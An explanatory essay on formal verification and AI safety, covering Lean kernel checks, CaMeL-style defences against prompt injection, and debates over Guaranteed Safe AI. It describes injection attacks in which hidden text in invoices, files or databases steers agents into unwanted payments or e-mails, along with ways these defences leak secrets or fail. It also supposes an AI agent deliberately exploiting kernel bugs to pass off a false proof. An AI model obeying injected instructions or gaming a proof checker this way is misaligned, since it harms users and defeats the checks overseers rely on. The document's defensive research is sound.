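Lean has since made these checks easier to run. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced a command in October that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction if standard assumptions of set theory are consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer.

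Con-leche's guarantee is also partial, because the official kernel checked its proof and con-leche runs on Lean's compiler and runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime could still make the Lean version give a wrong result, but Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same bug.

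These bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs. To exploit the July bug, someone had to write a program that ran while Lean was building the project and passed a malformed definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the front end, which would have rejected it. The published exploit also relied on two expressions that its author had padded until the kernel's internal fingerprints for them matched. A mathematician or engineer is very unlikely to do all this by accident. Rechecking a proof with a repaired kernel settles any remaining doubt about these particular bugs, and con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

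An AI agent under pressure to produce a proof might look for such a bug on purpose. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. But AI tools have become very good at finding kernel bugs, and few people will read a proof of several million lines, so it makes sense to check AI-written proofs more strictly. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to help check it.

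Checking lean-zip's theorem with more kernels would not have prevented the buffer overflow, because it happened in Lean's runtime while the compiled program was reading a file. De Moura wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler next. Until someone verifies the runtime too, users who open archives from strangers still need the fuzzing and the size checks.

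## AI agents: proofs about the code around the model

The lean-zip theorem covers a program that anyone can read line by line, but a large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, far more than the verifiers for image classifiers can handle. Nobody can fully specify what the model should say, either. Researchers have instead worked on the ordinary code around the model, which controls what it reads and which of its outputs take effect. This code can stop a deceived model from taking certain actions, but it can't establish that the remaining actions are right.

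An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as functions that read a file or send an e-mail. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments. The surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and repeats this until the task is finished.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in data that the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. The model receives the user's request and this data as one text. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that no known method reliably makes a model follow instructions in one part of the text and treat the rest only as data.

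Training has made models much better at resisting prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) attacked small teams of agents that had no defence outside the model. The attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and 1.5 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. None of the 949 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded. But these were fixed attacks from a benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that in a large public competition, attackers who could adapt succeeded against every frontier model tested.

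### A valid payment order with the wrong payee

The weakest guarantee in common use covers only the form of the model's output. A developer writes a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of each. As the model generates its answer piece by piece, the program blocks any piece that would break the schema. A finished payment order might look like this:

```json
{"payee": "Northside Plumbing", "account": "40718832", "amount": 240.00}
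```

The order fits the schema even if account 40718832 belongs to a thief. CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's typed interfaces have the same gap, but here a language model fills in the values and can get them wrong without any attack.

According to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models can produce valid JSON, the format of the payment order above. But the best accuracy for the values inside it was 83.0 percent for text sources, 67.2 percent for images and 23.7 percent for audio. If errors were independent, a model that gets 83 percent of values right would get all three of the order's fields right 57 percent of the time. A short invoice is probably easier than the benchmark's documents, so the real figure should be higher.

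*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) also reports likely content errors in outputs that passed the schema check, especially when models extracted facts or answered questions about compliance. An automatic scorer flagged these errors, but people had not yet confirmed them. The paper cites work by Ray in which strict schemas could raise the share of answers that were valid but wrong. One plausible reason is that a model has to fill a required field even when it doesn't know the answer.

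A schema is still worth having. It prevents crashes from malformed output, and a field that accepts only a number cannot carry a hidden instruction to the next program.

### How CaMeL works

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed using two models. One can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this idea with a system called CaMeL.

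Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice in the documents folder. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no files or messages. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to extract something from untrusted text, it calls a separate reading model. That model has no tools and can only return a value.
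4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

The plan might look like this, with simplified names:

```python
invoice = read_file("invoice.txt")
account = ask_reader("Find the account number", invoice)
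amount = ask_reader("Find the total", invoice)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
```

If an attacker has added a sentence to the invoice telling the agent to e-mail the user's bank statements to a stranger, the agent doesn't send them, because the plan has no line that sends e-mail and the planning model never reads the invoice.

The attacker could change the account number instead. The plan then runs as written, but `account` holds the attacker's number. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's design, which uses two separate models, would not prevent this. CaMeL's labels show that `account` came from an untrusted file, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient will stop the payment or require the user's approval.

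The same policy also blocks payment of an honest invoice, because the labels record where a value came from, and the plumber's real account number comes from the same kind of file.

### What CaMeL does and does not guarantee

Peters-Gill and colleagues give definitions that make CaMeL's intended guarantee precise. In plain words:

*Whatever the untrusted data contain, the agent makes only tool calls that a plan written from trusted information allows, and every call satisfies the operator's policies.*

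The part of the guarantee that covers the plan is called control-flow integrity. An operator who sets no policies gets only that part, so nothing blocks the thief's account number. The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is honest, that the tools label their data correctly and that the interpreter works.

Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, and in the worst case this leaves almost nothing of the guarantee. One task in AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for these attacks, asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that the planning model sometimes wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tools the agent called. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore control the agent, even though every call was in the plan.

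CaMeL also doesn't check what the agent tells the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a summary that repeats a malicious instruction from a document, which the user might carry out. It also points out that a program can reveal a secret through how many times it repeats a step or how long it takes.

CaMeL's guarantee is not formal in the first section's sense, because nobody has proved that its interpreter enforces it. CaMeL's creators called formalisation a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues then found several faults in the interpreter. For example, inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted.

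Another fault is that CaMeL can leak information through steps that the program skips. Suppose a plan changes a public variable only when a bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens, so an unchanged variable stays public, and anyone who sees it learns that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed plans from outside the interpreter, where it doesn't track labels. Each failure can reveal one bit of a secret, and many retries can reveal all of it.

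Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge other limits. In a passage that Willison quotes, they write that "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved". Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users who receive too many requests for approval may start to approve everything. A user who approves 50 routine requests in a day could well approve an attacker's payment order among them.

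### Task success on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67 percent of tasks in its original evaluation. Later tests with the policies switched on found much lower completion rates. *Kairos* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, covers all four settings. Garby and colleagues ran only the 16 banking tasks, three times each.

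| Test | Undefended agent | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | not reported | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | not reported | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| *Kairos*, one of three agent models | 87.0% | not reported | 40.4% |

The banking figures are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way because there are few tasks, but other results are consistent with them. *SecureClaw* (2026), also about a competing defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and that none of 629 attacks succeeded against it. In the *Kairos* test, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 28.3 to 0.4 percent.

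Much of the drop in completed tasks comes from the policies, and some policies cause a smaller drop than others. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent completed 33.2 percent of tasks under the policy from FIDES, a similar system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). That policy prohibits consequential actions once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The agent completed 62.5 percent under a policy based on where each piece of data came from, and 83.7 percent with only AgentDojo's built-in defence.

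Low attack rates on this benchmark are weak evidence that the policies work. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack requires a tool call or file that an ordinary plan would never include, so separating planning from reading is normally enough to defeat it. The policies matter mainly in the other 47 combinations.

It is easy to expect too much from these results, because CaMeL offers the stronger guarantee when run with policies but completes more tasks without them, and nobody has run a system that does both. Willison noted that CaMeL was the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, but he also reported its limits. No operator appears to be on record as dropping another safeguard because of CaMeL.

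### A machine-checked version

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved that if two runs of any LLMbda program differ only in their secrets, an observer allowed to see only public data has the same chance of seeing each result, apart from differences in whether the program finishes. Lean checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that actually calls the language model. That interpreter still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, as lean-zip does.

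The Randori agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies throughout. It can do this partly because a plan may "endorse" an untrusted value, which means the agent treats it as trusted from then on. The planning model must write any endorsement into the plan before the agent reads outside data, so an injected instruction cannot add one. The theorem about secrets holds even for plans that endorse data.

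Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both times, as in the plumber's invoice example, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent could no longer pay genuine bills from files either. Debenedetti and colleagues had already considered this case and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. Tracking where data came from cannot stop this attack, because that requires knowing whether the bill is genuine.

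### Longer plans, screens and teams of agents

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the call it applies to, which may be late in a long task. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into states and transitions and runs a model checker on it before the program runs, as Amazon's engineers do with their designs. The checker can test rules about the order of events, such as "never disconnect a computer from the network before the response team has approved it". If the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns a counterexample and the planning model tries again. The translation treats every loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so the checker may reject safe plans.

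Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The paper's agent kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

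Policies are also of little use when an agent acts by clicking on a screen. A rule can restrict who receives an e-mail, but "click at this position" may mean logging in or deleting a file, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues showed that a misleading image or pop-up can steer the agent down a branch the attacker prefers. They tested extra checks that compare several views of the page, which reduce the risk but give no guarantee.

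CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asked a second agent to read a database, summarised the result and put the summary into a request to a third agent, which could send messages. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the third agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, including an instruction that an attacker had hidden in the database, and added an e-mail to its plan.

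They also proved that this problem occurs more generally. Suppose two or more agents form a hierarchy, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and agents can pass results to one another in their requests. Then there is a user request for which the whole system lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving planner never sees. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this system, but attacks on separate CaMeL agents had succeeded only 0.2 percent of the time on average. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL without policies lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the drops were 13.4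 and 0.85 points. That is encouraging, because these drops may keep shrinking as models get better at planning ahead. But the new system extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it inherits the fault with skipped steps.

*Flowsh* (2026) applies similar tracking to an agent's command line, where a single command can do almost anything. In its stricter setting, tasks took 25 to 34 percent longer. AgentDojo may make defences look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks that require the agent to adjust more along the way. With every defence built around GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer of these tasks than it did undefended.

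### From a layer to a whole system

Even a perfect version of CaMeL could not establish that the user owes the plumber money, because that is a fact about the world outside the agent. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal guarantees to such facts. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
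- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that the AI satisfies the specification, according to the world model

The verifier can check the AI's outputs one at a time, so nobody has to understand the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only the relation between inputs and outputs. CaMeL has no world model, so its policies can restrict who receives a payment but not what happens as a result.

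The guarantee need not be absolute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model may be wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then it is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. For 90 percent over 1,000 steps, the world model's ε would have to be 0.0001. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, and Murray and van Oorschot were doubtful about estimates of this kind.

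### People, biology and harm

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that nobody can build an adequate world model for the AI threats that matter most. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data about the body's starting state. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.

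People are at least as hard to model as viruses. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, a developer would have to know who will read it and where they will repeat it.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification but says that the proposal moves the problem without solving it. Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent that time studying the threats directly. He says that proving DNA safe for humans, as a related proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro would require, might take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

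Harm is also hard to specify. Dickson mentions real photographs that mislead when shown out of context, which a rule against false images would allow. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They add that a measurable substitute for harm may work well in normal use but fail when a capable AI optimises against it. Tramèr and colleagues found a small version of this problem in image classifiers, where a limit on pixel changes was a poor substitute for "still shows the same digit".

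### The replies

The most convincing reply is to seek narrower guarantees. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower ones, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine that refuses every sequence on a fixed list needs no model of the human body. This partial guarantee would be useful, but it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Dickson was attacking a broader claim in the same paper, that a verifier could bound the risk of harmful uses for any sequence.

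*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model has to be sound but not exact. For example, a model might establish only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to prove safety for all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but the set has to include what people really do. If the set is too large, the verifier may be unable to prove anything, as happened to some neural network verifiers when they allowed for rounding errors.

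Dickson also complains that advocates promise certainty when engineers can offer only estimates. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that there are options in between, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1 percent. This bound is stronger than an estimate, but it holds only if the world model is right.

The reply therefore also relies on other safeguards. A monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simpler backup system when they differ. The proof then only has to show that the backup could still recover over the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the main system will always be safe. This suits a power plant or a robot with a safe state to return to, but it would not help after an e-mail has been sent or a virus released, because no backup system can undo those actions.

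Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's knowledge might be spread across its parameters in a form that people can't audit and verifiers can't use, and a plan can succeed even if the model behind it isn't accurate enough for a proof.

They argue more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This can help, as seL4's published list of assumptions did, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it true. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified properties of the landing software, but not the physical landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so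 even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of that risk.

### The state of the research in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) listed guaranteed safety by design as a research topic, but noted that formal world models "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse. It cites early results for parts of the problem and presents the whole as a vision. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, as Google DeepMind's millions of lines of proof about Signal's code show, but those proofs concern software, which people already knew how to model formally.

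The best-known effort to build the full system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it before Nora Ammann took over. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original plan in early 2024 was to demonstrate the economic value of frontier AI in business-critical and safety-critical settings.

ARIA has since changed its plan for one of the programme's technical areas and moved resources into the mathematical tools for modelling and verification. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA says it expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Both fields deal largely with code and circuits, which engineers can already describe formally, so the objections about bodies and minds have less force there.
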